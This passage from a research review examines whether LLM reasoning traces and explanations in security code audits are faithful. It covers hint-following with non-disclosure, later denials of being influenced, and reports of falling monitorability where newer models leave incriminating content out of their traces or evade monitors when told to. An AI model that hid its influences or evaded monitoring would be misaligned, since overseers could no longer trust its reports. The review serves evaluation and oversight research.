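### Why 20.7% is not a disclosure rate

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure for 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. When asked to think step by step, the models mentioned a misleading cue in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta concludes that about four in five influences go unreported.

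But the 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the cue had no visible effect. In one such trial, a tag shown to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the meaning of GDP as "General Development Plan". The model correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. If the tag didn't affect the answer, the explanation could leave it out and still be faithful.

The 1,281 trials in the main experiment in which a model chose the cued answer are more informative. The model mentioned the cue in 899 of them, or 70%. That rate overstates how often models mention a cue without being told to, because in about a third of all trials models were told to report any hints, and Mehta counted a mention in every one of those. In 382 of the other 3,819 trials, or 10%, the model chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue.

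Even in those 382 cases, the cue may not always have influenced the answer. Mehta didn't record what the models would have answered without a cue, and the models also chose uncued wrong answers up to 1,075 times. If ordinary mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, they could account for roughly 540 of the 1,281 cued answers.

After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Models said they had noticed the hint in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, which Mehta takes as evidence of deliberate omission. But the question is leading and the hint is still in the conversation, so a model may find it only when asked. Mehta accepts that the question could have inflated the figure. The paper also lists 317 cases in which a model silently followed a hint and then "denied" it, but reports only about 33 denials of having noticed a hint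 in the trials where that could happen. These figures would be consistent if, in most of the 317 cases, the model admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had any influence.

An auditor might try asking the model to list everything that influenced it. Mehta tested something close to this, and the models also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Part of this may be a counting error, because the software that looked for mentions accepted words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of one. But in a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% under this instruction, and the share of cued answers rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta warns that the questions differed between conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, auditors have good reason to ask about influences in a separate run, after the model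 has given its verdict.

### The newest models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post based on work with an automated research system from Redwood Research, found that recent models still follow cues often enough for the test to work, contrary to Anthropic's reports on its own recent models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) All 30 models covered in the post, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, followed cues, though less often when the cue was wrong. OpenAI's models became less likely to disclose cues between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong cues but rarely mentioned them.

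Every model disclosed wrong cues more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Ordinary variation explains part of the gap. A right cue can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it, and the model may get the same question right on a second attempt without help. The post controls for this by asking the models these questions five times without the cue and dropping those that a model ever answered correctly, about 41% of them. The gap shrank to 19 points but persisted in all 30 models. Young cites a similar pattern from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

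If the same holds for code, an explanation is least likely to mention the comment "unsafe, fix later" when the comment is right and the model correctly judges the function unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, a related measure of how well someone reading a trace can detect a particular behaviour. According to the card, Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they don't give a disclosure rate for ordinary work, but they suggest that newer models won't automatically have more revealing traces.

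### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues kept the question the same but cut the model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. According to Young, the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that the evidence of unfaithfulness was strongest for larger models.

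A researcher could stop the model's reasoning about `evict_entry`, the cache function from Hu's work on VERA, before it reaches the calls to `free` and ask for a verdict. If the model still answers "vulnerable", it didn't need to write the rest of the reasoning to reach that verdict, although the rest may still be true.

If editing the explanation changes the verdict, the model was using the text, but it may have gone along with an edited passage that it would never have written. The test also doesn't identify what led the model to write its reasons. For example, a comment in the code could lead the model to list arguments for "vulnerable", and those arguments could then determine the verdict. The explanation would pass the test without mentioning the comment.

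*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for steps that models seem to write after settling on an answer. Cutting the trace at such a step preserved or improved the correctness of the final answer more often than cutting at a comparable step in the same trace. This suggests that many of these steps describe a decision the model has already made. The paper also found that models change course partway through on some harder tasks.

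Another method, described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), removes the information in one reasoning step from the model's parameters instead of from its text, then measures the effect on the model's prediction. This avoids feeding the model unnatural text, though the removal could also damage related knowledge. An auditor using a hosted model can seldom run either test, because this test requires access to the parameters and editing a trace requires a provider that lets users see and replace it.

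### Changing the factor that the explanation names

This test requires only the code and the ability to query the model again. If a model labels MITRE's array function vulnerable because the index has no lower limit, the auditor can add that limit and ask for a new verdict. The function's error branch would still be unsafe, so the auditor has to either fix that too or check whether the new explanation still cites the missing limit.

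Patched pairs allow a similar comparison on real code. But to test faithfulness, a researcher has to change the factor the model cited, which may not be what the developers fixed.

A change of verdict also needs a control. A model might answer "safe" whenever it sees an extra check, regardless of what the check does. Suppose someone runs each version 20 times and gets these invented results:

| Version | "Vulnerable" verdicts |
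|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Both places repaired | 4 of 20 |
| Existing upper-limit check repeated | 17 of 20 |

These results would be good evidence that the verdict depends on the missing protection. If the repeated check had also cut the count to 5, the model would seem to be responding to the presence of checks rather than to what they do. Even with the favourable result, a comment could also have contributed, because a verdict can depend on several things.

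### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from that activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a cue. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as another model that read the whole reasoning trace, and those applied after the reasoning did better than that other model.

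Information about whether the model will use the cue is present very early in its internal activity, which reveals some things that a reader of the trace would miss. But a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the answer. To show that the information does affect it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic has also traced individual computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that Anthropic found cases in which the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, while its internal computation followed different steps. The paper concludes that written reasoning "was never really their own reasoning in the first place". These cases show that a model can invent its written reasoning, but the general claim goes too far, because in other experiments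 answers sometimes did depend on the text.

### When a task needs written reasoning

A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its trace may add nothing. On a harder task, it may have to write down an intermediate result and use it later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025), who argue that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If so, many cue tests make traces look less faithful than they are, because the model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out.

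*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* offers some evidence for this view. It reports that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems require more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. The changes of course on harder tasks also support it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found something similar in coding work in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o read the traces of OpenAI's o3-mini for signs that it was cheating on its tasks, which could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. So a trace can be worth reading even if it omits a great deal.

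For an obvious bug, such as an unbounded copy of a user's text into a small buffer, the model may decide on "vulnerable" immediately and write its reasons afterwards. The explanation is then weak evidence of how it decided. This is less of a problem because a reader can easily check a short argument about one line against the code.

A long audit may be different, because following a value through six functions probably requires the model to record what it finds along the way. An auditor could learn from those notes which functions the model examined and what it assumed about each. But a long trace can also include reasoning that the model didn't need to write down, and it can omit the reasons for some decisions. The model might need to write down where a value goes, yet decide which file to open first, or when to stop looking, without recording why. If a code comment reads "input already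 validated", the model could also skip the work that would have made the trace informative.

A trace's length is a poor sign that the model needed the reasoning to reach its verdict. Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and disclosure rate. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths". None of these experiments measured faithfulness in security audits, so the case for trusting traces from long audits is still an extrapolation from other tasks.

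### Why the tests disagree

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which change a model's input and compare its answers are not suited to the explanations that language models write. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and even a missing comma can change the answer. A model may also ignore the altered input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models keep predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers remove every word that expresses it.

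These problems make single runs hard to interpret. If the model stops calling a function vulnerable after someone deletes a comment, the comment may have mattered, or the verdict may already have been unstable. Repeated runs and neutral edits help distinguish the two, as in the invented results for the array function. The Redwood post had to drop 41% of its questions, so the problem is large enough to affect published results.

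The measured score also depends on which model judges the traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. The Redwood post also reports failing to reproduce Anthropic's figures for the model, even with Anthropic's cues. Claude Opus 4.8 judged R1's traces far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while the much older Claude 3 Opus came close to Anthropic's figure on the same traces. Nobody has correct labels to check the judges against.

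Researchers also disagree about what a faithful explanation has to mention. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Young, argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue. Suppose a comment makes a model look more closely at an array read, and the model then finds the missing limit. A cue test would fail an explanation that gives only the missing limit, because it omits the comment, even though the explanation may accurately report what settled the verdict.

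OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses 13 tests. Some are based on interventions, others on the process or on properties of the outcome. A broad set is less likely than a single test to reward a model for disclosing one familiar cue. The tests still measure what a reader can detect from a trace, which may be less than a full account of what drove the verdict.

A figure such as "70% faithful" therefore shouldn't serve as a fixed score for a model. Comparisons are safer when the cue, questions and judge stay the same, but they still apply only to that setup, and most published comparisons use multiple-choice questions.

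### What provider summaries leave out

An auditor using a hosted model usually sees a summary of the trace, so the summary also has to be faithful to the trace. There is little evidence on whether such summaries are faithful. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a security study, recovered some hidden traces and found that Claude's hidden reasoning on programming-contest problems was about five times as long as the summary shown to users.

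A summary can be shorter than the reasoning trace without losing anything important. But the researchers also examined recovered traces for competition mathematics problems, 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which dealt with how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. An auditor would want to know that, because it suggests that the derivation may not have produced the answer.

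This sample is too small to show how often summaries lose the substance of a trace, and it contains no security audits. The study also doesn't measure whether summaries preserve mentions of cues. That makes the newest disclosure figures harder to interpret, because the Redwood post had only summaries for the GPT models and the latest Claude models. GPT-5.6 may rarely write about the cues it follows, or its summaries may leave those mentions out.

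### Which parts of the code a detector responds to

*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that highlight the lines a vulnerability detector supposedly relied on. The detectors were smaller neural networks that labelled code as vulnerable or safe without writing explanations.

Researchers took the ten highest-ranked lines in each function and targeted them for an hour with a directed fuzzer, a tool that tries to reach chosen places in a program. They then replayed any crashes to check whether the highlighted lines had run before the failure and how close they were to it. The tests used 142 vulnerable versions of three open-source programs. The best method scored 15.5% on the measure of how many highlighted lines ran on the way to a crash, compared with 8.2% for lines chosen at random within the vulnerable functions.

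The crash evidence often conflicted with the results of a more common test, which removes the highlighted lines and checks whether the detector changes its verdict. One example is a flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. A function counts the characters in a string, but the count can overflow and become negative, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The detector stopped calling the code vulnerable when the researchers removed the line that increases the count and the line that returns it, but not when they removed the line that reserves the memory, which is closer to the crash.

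This looks more like a difference between faithfulness and correctness than the weakness in the removal test that Ganz and colleagues take it to be. Removing lines tests what the detector depended on, while a crash shows where the program failed. If a detector relies on irrelevant lines, a faithful explanation should point to them. Distance from the crash is also an imperfect measure of correctness. In this example, the line that increases the count is closer to the root cause than the line that crashes, because the overflow begins there.

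A 2026 Colorado State thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, examined the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct using prompts that contained the function to check and several similar functions with their correct labels. Layer Integrated Gradients then scored each token (a word or a piece of one). This method moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each token along the way.

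Fewer than 2% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens belonged to the known vulnerable code, even when the verdict was right. That code made up about 1–2% of the prompt, so the scoring method picked its tokens no more often than random selection would have. Between 40% and 52% of the top 50 came from the labelled examples, although the examples made up roughly 70–80% of the prompt.

These results may reflect the scoring method as much as the model. The thesis tested only one small model with one method, and acknowledges that the method may not suit long, structured prompts. It also located the vulnerable tokens mainly by comparing each function with its repaired version, which works poorly when the flaw is missing code. For example, MITRE's original array function lacks the check `index >= 0`, so it contains no token that can be scored for that omission.

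Even perfect scores would leave out most of what an explanation claims. Suppose they showed that a verdict on the array function depended mainly on `index`, `<` and `len`. A model that noticed the missing lower limit and one that misread `<` as `<=` could both have relied on those tokens, but only the first would have found the flaw.

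## What moves a model's verdict besides the code

Researchers can also test what a security verdict depends on by changing the input and asking the model again, as in a cue test. The verdict should change if they repair only the flaw, and stay the same if they rewrite the function without changing what it does. They can also keep the code unchanged and vary what the model reads alongside it, such as the author's job title or a note from another tool.

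### Repairing the flaw

In a patched-pair test, a model has to flag the vulnerable version of a function and clear the repaired one. It can fail by flagging both, clearing both, or getting them the wrong way round.

Lu and colleagues found that even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the repaired version in fewer than 30% of pairs. This doesn't support their conclusion that a model that identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the flaw. For example, if a model explains the flaw correctly in half of the pairs and gets both versions right in 25%, it has understood the repair in half of the cases where it understood the flaw.

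Newer models also do poorly on verdicts alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, six sets of function pairs. The models judged between 6% and 25% of pairs correctly. The study also tested 61 open models with up to 36 billion parameters. Of all 68 models, 65 did worse than a coin toss for each function, which would get 25% of pairs right.

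Many models lean heavily towards one answer, which lowers their score regardless of how well they can tell vulnerable code from safe code. They can therefore score below a coin flip without being worse than a coin flip at telling the two apart. A model that flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code contains, gets *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs right and the same share reversed. That is 25% when *p* is 0.5, but only 9% when *p* is 0.9. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes this effect, because the result is zero for any model that ignores the code. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

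The most recent results come from Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*. They used 200 pairs from PrimeVul, a public collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities. In their system, a model searches the project's files and lists suspicious statements, and a second agent then investigates each one.

| Model | Study | Flagged when vulnerable | Flagged when repaired | Pairs right | Right minus reversed |
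|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 93% | 84% | 11% | 9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 71% | 55% | 18% | 16 points |
| Grok 4.3 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 78% | 57% | 25% | 22 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Pinzger and colleagues | 42% | 23% | 24% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Pinzger and colleagues | 59% | 37% | 26% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Pinzger and colleagues | 84% | 61% | 30% | 23 points |
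| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pinzger and colleagues | 94% | 54% | 42% | 40 points |

(The first three rows cover 1,000 pairs from several sources, with flag rates calculated from the published outcomes. The Opus 5.5 row is for its highest reasoning setting.)

Opus 5.5 told the versions apart more often than Opus 4.8, getting 42% of the PrimeVul pairs in Pinzger's sample right, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 in Cichoń and Dmitruk's. But Opus 4.8 saw each function alone, so the tests differed in more than the model. Context can matter a good deal. *ChainVul* (2026) reports that supplying the code along the chain to the root cause raised F1 scores by 7.5–13.0% on flaws that needed that context.

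For 73 of the 84 pairs that Opus 5.5 judged correctly, it also pointed to the right statement and gave an explanation that a model judge accepted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 42 of its 59.

Even so, Opus 5.5 flagged more than half of the repaired functions. It may have recognized the repair and flagged something else. When Pinzger and colleagues stopped penalizing alarms about anything other than the repaired flaw, and no longer required the exact line, Opus 5.5 got 151 of 200 pairs right (75.5%). It had cleared only about 92 repaired functions, so at least 59 of those 151 pairs include an alarm about something else. The scoring doesn't show whether those alarms point to real flaws.

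In 64 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models, the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code received the same verdict more often than the model's flag rate would predict. Their main conclusion is that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. "Influences" would be safer, because the repair had some effect too. For 30 of the models, correct pairs, in which only the vulnerable version was flagged, outnumbered reversed ones by more than chance would explain. The analysis also covers only verdicts, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored the repair from one that detected it but flagged another line.

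In pairs of vulnerable and repaired code of nearly equal length, the typical probe trained on an open model's internal activity ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a simple count of code words. On the wider set of pairs, the written verdicts of six of these models did so only 50–57% of the time. The models therefore seem to hold information about the repair that their verdicts don't reflect. However, the probe did little better than chance when the repair removed code instead of adding it, so it may have learned to recognise an added check rather than the absence of a flaw.

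### The same mistakes in both versions, and in six models

Hu's team examined the explanations behind the verdicts, using the records that models fill in for VERA, the team's explanation checker. Across 777 pairs of code samples from before and after a patch, VERA reported a scope error (an invented or omitted variable or operation) in both versions for 51% of pairs, and a contradictory verdict in both for 57%. In 32% of pairs, the two versions' errors matched on every check.

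Some of this overlap is coincidence. VERA reports scope errors in about half of all records, so two unrelated records would both have one about 25% of the time. For contradictory verdicts, the figure would be about 38%. The rest is real repetition, but much of it is expected because a repair usually leaves most of a function unchanged. If a model omits a pointer on line 3 and the repair is on line 40, the same omission will probably appear in both records. Hu and colleagues take the repetition as evidence that code patterns drive the false alarms. The repetition is better evidence that the misreadings are stable, since a model could repeat a misreading and still take the repair into account.

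Their comparison between models is more useful to an auditor. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and smaller models from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Zhipu and Alibaba, judged the same 1,468 functions. All six flagged 103 of the safe functions, while all six missed only 37 of the real vulnerabilities. The functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one safe, so roughly 734 were safe, and the 103 are about 14% of those. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to flag about 72% of safe functions to produce that much agreement. Hu's team report a rate that high for one weakness type, unreleased resources, and call it a major outlier.

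The models probably share some of their false alarms, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. An auditor who asks five more models about a finding may get the same mistake from all five. Some of the 103 functions may also contain an unrecorded flaw, or look dangerous only because the excerpt leaves out a caller.

Hu and colleagues also report that VERA found a reasoning error in 98% of these unanimous false alarms. This adds little, because VERA also reports errors in more than 90% of ordinary records.

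### Rewriting code without changing what it does

If someone renames `index` to `total` in MITRE's array function and adds an unused calculation, the function still doesn't check the array index against a lower limit. A model that follows the logic should give the same verdict and root cause.

Lu's team ran this test on 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection written for testing security tools. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes from a list of 26. They left the lines containing the root cause unchanged. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two of the researchers checked that its meaning hadn't changed.

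| Model | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 58 |
| Grok 4 | 69 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 24 |
| Average of all ten models | 53 | 27 |

These are reasoning F1 scores with the basic prompt. They count a flaw as found only if the model gives the right cause. The average score halved, falling by 26.7 percentage points, not 26.7% as Lu and colleagues describe it.

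When the prompt named the weakness type, the average fell by only 14.5 points, from 62 to 48. The hint may have helped models ignore the clutter and look in the right place. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51 to 58, and the researchers found that it explicitly recognised the inserted changes.

The original and rewritten sets don't match exactly. The published percentages imply that 50 of the original programs were vulnerable but 52 of the rewritten ones. A difference of two programs in a hundred can't explain a fall of this size. A bigger limitation is that Juliet programs are short and artificial. Lu and colleagues argue that real code would be harder still, which is plausible, but real code also seldom contains the kind of junk they inserted.

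Researchers have repeated the patched-pair test on recent models, but no published study appears to have rerun the rewriting test on the strongest models of 2026. Two related studies of other models had similar results. *SoK* (2025), a review that includes its own experiments on six language models, found that resistance to superficial changes varied widely and was barely related to accuracy on unaltered code. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that rewriting code also worsened the performance of models trained specifically to detect vulnerabilities without explaining them. An auditor therefore can't infer from a good benchmark score that a model will handle an unfamiliar coding style well.

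### Changing what surrounds the code

Review tools usually give a model context besides the code, often the author's name, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code identical and changed only this kind of context. They tested eight models on PrimeVul's 435 pairs and on more than 2,200 vulnerable functions in Java and Python.

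| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author, first wording | A principal security engineer | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author, second wording | A long-time contributor known for efficient code | A first-time contributor with a rejected change |
| Task, first wording | Clearing safe code avoids delays | Missing a flaw can cause a breach |
| Task, second wording | Verify that the code follows guidelines | Identify violations of guidelines |
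| Earlier result, first wording | Marked safe | Marked vulnerable |
| Earlier result, second wording | Passed security checks | Did not pass |

The main measure is the recall gap, which is recall with the alarming version minus recall with the reassuring one. If a model flags 70% of the vulnerable functions when a junior developer supposedly wrote them and 50% when a principal engineer did, the gap is 20 points. A negative gap means the model found more vulnerable functions with the reassuring version.

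These are the gaps for C and C++, in percentage points, with the first wording before the second:

| Model | Author | Task | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6, +20.9 | +36.3, +15.0 | +9.2, +9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6, +45.9 | +35.0, +29.7 | +40.9, +20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9, +17.5 | +19.8, +22.0 | +25.4, +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6, +11.2 | +25.5, +30.4 | +27.7, +9.7 |
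| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5, +25.5 | +29.7, +26.0 | −9.4, +21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4, +1.1 | +21.5, +11.5 | −9.3, −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7, −0.4 | +13.6, +16.9 | +28.1, +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8, +0.0 | +19.9, +5.6 | +4.3, +7.8 |

The author's description changed the open models' verdicts a great deal and the three commercial models' verdicts very little. The task wording shifted all eight models' verdicts in the expected direction. The effect of an earlier result depended on the model. Claude strongly tended to follow an explicit label, while GPT-5.2 flagged fewer functions after reading that an earlier analysis had marked them vulnerable.

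Changing the wording of the prompt didn't make the models better at detection. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra percentage point of recall came with an increase of about one point in the share of repaired functions wrongly flagged. Someone who adds "a junior developer wrote this" to a prompt will get more alarms, but shouldn't expect a larger share of them to be right.

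The largest effect, a 25-point drop in recall compared with a neutral prompt, may be partly due to the model following the prompt. The prompt said that false alarms delay the pipeline, which is a reason to report fewer doubtful findings, and a human reviewer might react the same way. Shahriar's team also acknowledge that verifying compliance and identifying violations are different tasks. The tests involving the code's author and an earlier scan result show outside influence more clearly, although a failed scan is normally a sensible reason to look harder.

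Shahriar and colleagues reply that looking harder at sound code shouldn't produce more false alarms, but false alarms rose. They also read GPT-5.2's explanations for nine flaws that it missed both with the neutral prompt and when told a junior developer wrote the code, but flagged when told the author was a security engineer. Two explanations identified the real flaw, two were partly right, and five were wrong. In one of the five cases, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program. GPT-5.2 first called the function safe, then flagged it for a "potential dangling pointer" that didn't exist.

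### A gap near zero can hide many changes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions when the author's seniority changed. It called 12 functions safe with the senior author and vulnerable with the junior one, and 15 the other way round. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall gap was only −0.7 points.

Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of the author's description. Random variation between runs would produce much the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require counting how many verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice. GPT-5.2's changes were more lopsided, with 23 in one direction and 5 in the other, but its gap was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers repeated the test on a smaller set.

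Either way, an average near zero doesn't show that an individual finding is reliable. For each of the 27 functions, the model's answer changes depending on the run or on who supposedly wrote the code.

The study can't show whether models conceal these influences, because it limited each explanation to ten words. That is barely enough to name a flaw, so failing to mention the code's author is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. People could also supply misleading context deliberately, which is another reason to keep context separate from the code in review tools.

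### True and false notes about the same line

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models treat claims that, unlike an author's job title, can be checked against the code. An example is the claim that line 12 tests an index. The study covers 916 PrimeVul pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

They wrote an analyser that lists risky operations in a function, such as array reads and releases of memory, and records which conditions always hold at each one and which protection is missing. They then made false versions of these notes. In one vulnerable function, an index called `pps_id` has no lower limit, the same mistake as in MITRE's array function. The false assurance was that line 12 checks `pps_id >= 0`, but line 12 only returns an error code. The false alarms were notes that a repaired function lacked a check it actually had. A reader could refute either kind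 by reading the function.

The main comparison is between false notes and true notes about the same operations, so both audits include notes of similar form in the same place. The results for the first four configurations were:

| Model | Flaws found: true notes, then false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes, then false alarms | Answers disputing false assurances | Answers disputing false alarms |
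|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% | 45% | 36% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and helped it find only one that it had missed with them. False alarms led it to wrongly flag fewer safe functions, apparently because they directed it to the line in question, where it found the check and cleared the function.

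Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, after fixing their hypothesis and analysis in advance. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by up to 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

Accuracy is an awkward measure here because a model that already flags nearly everything has little room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim. For assurances, this is the rise in "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions compared with true notes. For alarms, it is the rise in "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions. The asymmetry is the assurance figure minus the alarm figure, and would be zero if models followed both kinds equally. It averaged +0.16 across the seven new models, with a 95% confidence interval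 from +0.10 to +0.24. False assurances moved verdicts about 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable".

The 19-point loss is measured against audits with true notes, not audits without notes. On a vulnerable function, the true notes include a warning that a check is missing, so the false version removes a correct warning as well as adding a false assurance. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, though the gain wasn't statistically significant. Its 11-point loss might be nearer 5 points when compared with an audit without notes. Showing every true note, relevant or not, changed overall accuracy by only 2 points.

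### Whether models can check the notes, and whether they do

False assurances could be harder to refute than false alarms, because a model can refute an alarm by pointing to the check, but to refute an assurance it has to confirm that the function contains no such check. Liu and Gao tested this by having deepseek-chat verify each note against the code in a separate call. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually catch both when asked.

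Difficulty still has some effect on the verdict. On 57 pairs with both kinds of note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 repaired ones. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so anyone who used such a step to delete notes would lose many good ones.

Telling the model in the audit prompt to be careful did not reliably help. One version presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the original functions. On a fresh set, the gain was smaller, from 38% to 45%, and no longer significant. Liu and Gao had chosen the wording because it did best on the first set, which probably exaggerated its effect there. Printing the cited source line beside each note didn't help either, even though the line contradicted the false claim.

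Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The audit prompt then listed the confirmed notes, followed by those that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed beforehand, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% wasn't significant. Withholding the refuted notes had helped less in development, so telling the model that the code contradicts them seems to matter.

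In Shahriar's study, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 followed a bare "vulnerable" label more than a bare "safe" one. This may be because a model can check an alarm about a named line against the code, while a bare label gives it nothing specific to check. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess. Liu and Gao's models all came from four Chinese companies, most ran with reasoning turned off, and each saw only one function at a time. Nobody has established that false assurances would sway current Claude, GPT or Gemini models as much when those models can search a whole project.

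### When the explanation mentions the note

Liu and Gao changed only the notes, so their results are good evidence that the notes caused some of the verdicts. The results don't show which ones, because a model's answers can vary between runs even at its most predictable setting.

Some explanations show that the model relied on something other than the code. When static analysis notes falsely reported a check, models often wrote that "the static analysis notes confirm" it and moved on to other operations. The claim about the code is false, but the auditor can see where it came from and which line to inspect. If the model had written only that line 12 checks the index, the auditor could still have refuted the claim, but would have had no sign that it came from another tool.

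Disputing a note doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. In 14 of the 35 cases where qwen-plus disputed a false alarm, it still called the repaired function vulnerable. It may have found another concern, or the alarm may have influenced its verdict anyway.

No published study appears to have measured a disclosure rate for security audits like those in the general cue tests. Liu and Gao come closest. In their study, two model annotators labelled 80 answers for whether the verdict relied on a note taken at face value, and the annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.75). But an answer can cite a note even if the verdict would have been the same without it, so that label doesn't isolate the verdicts that the note changed.

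Liu and Gao have released all their models' responses, so someone could make a first estimate by counting how many explanations for changed verdicts cite the false note. The sample would be small, because deepseek-chat stopped detecting only ten flaws when given false assurances in the main comparison, and two of those responses ended without a verdict, leaving eight explanations to read. A proper study would need more models, room for full explanations, and repeated runs with unchanged notes as a control.

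## Controlled studies of whether explanations help people decide

To find out whether explanations improve auditors' decisions, researchers have to give people findings with and without explanations and compare what they decide.

### What counts as a better decision

An auditor should accept real findings, identify their root causes, and reject false ones. Time matters because most teams have more findings than they can check. Confidence matters because auditors use it to decide what to check again. Their confidence is well calibrated if, for example, roughly 80% of the decisions they feel 80% sure about are right.

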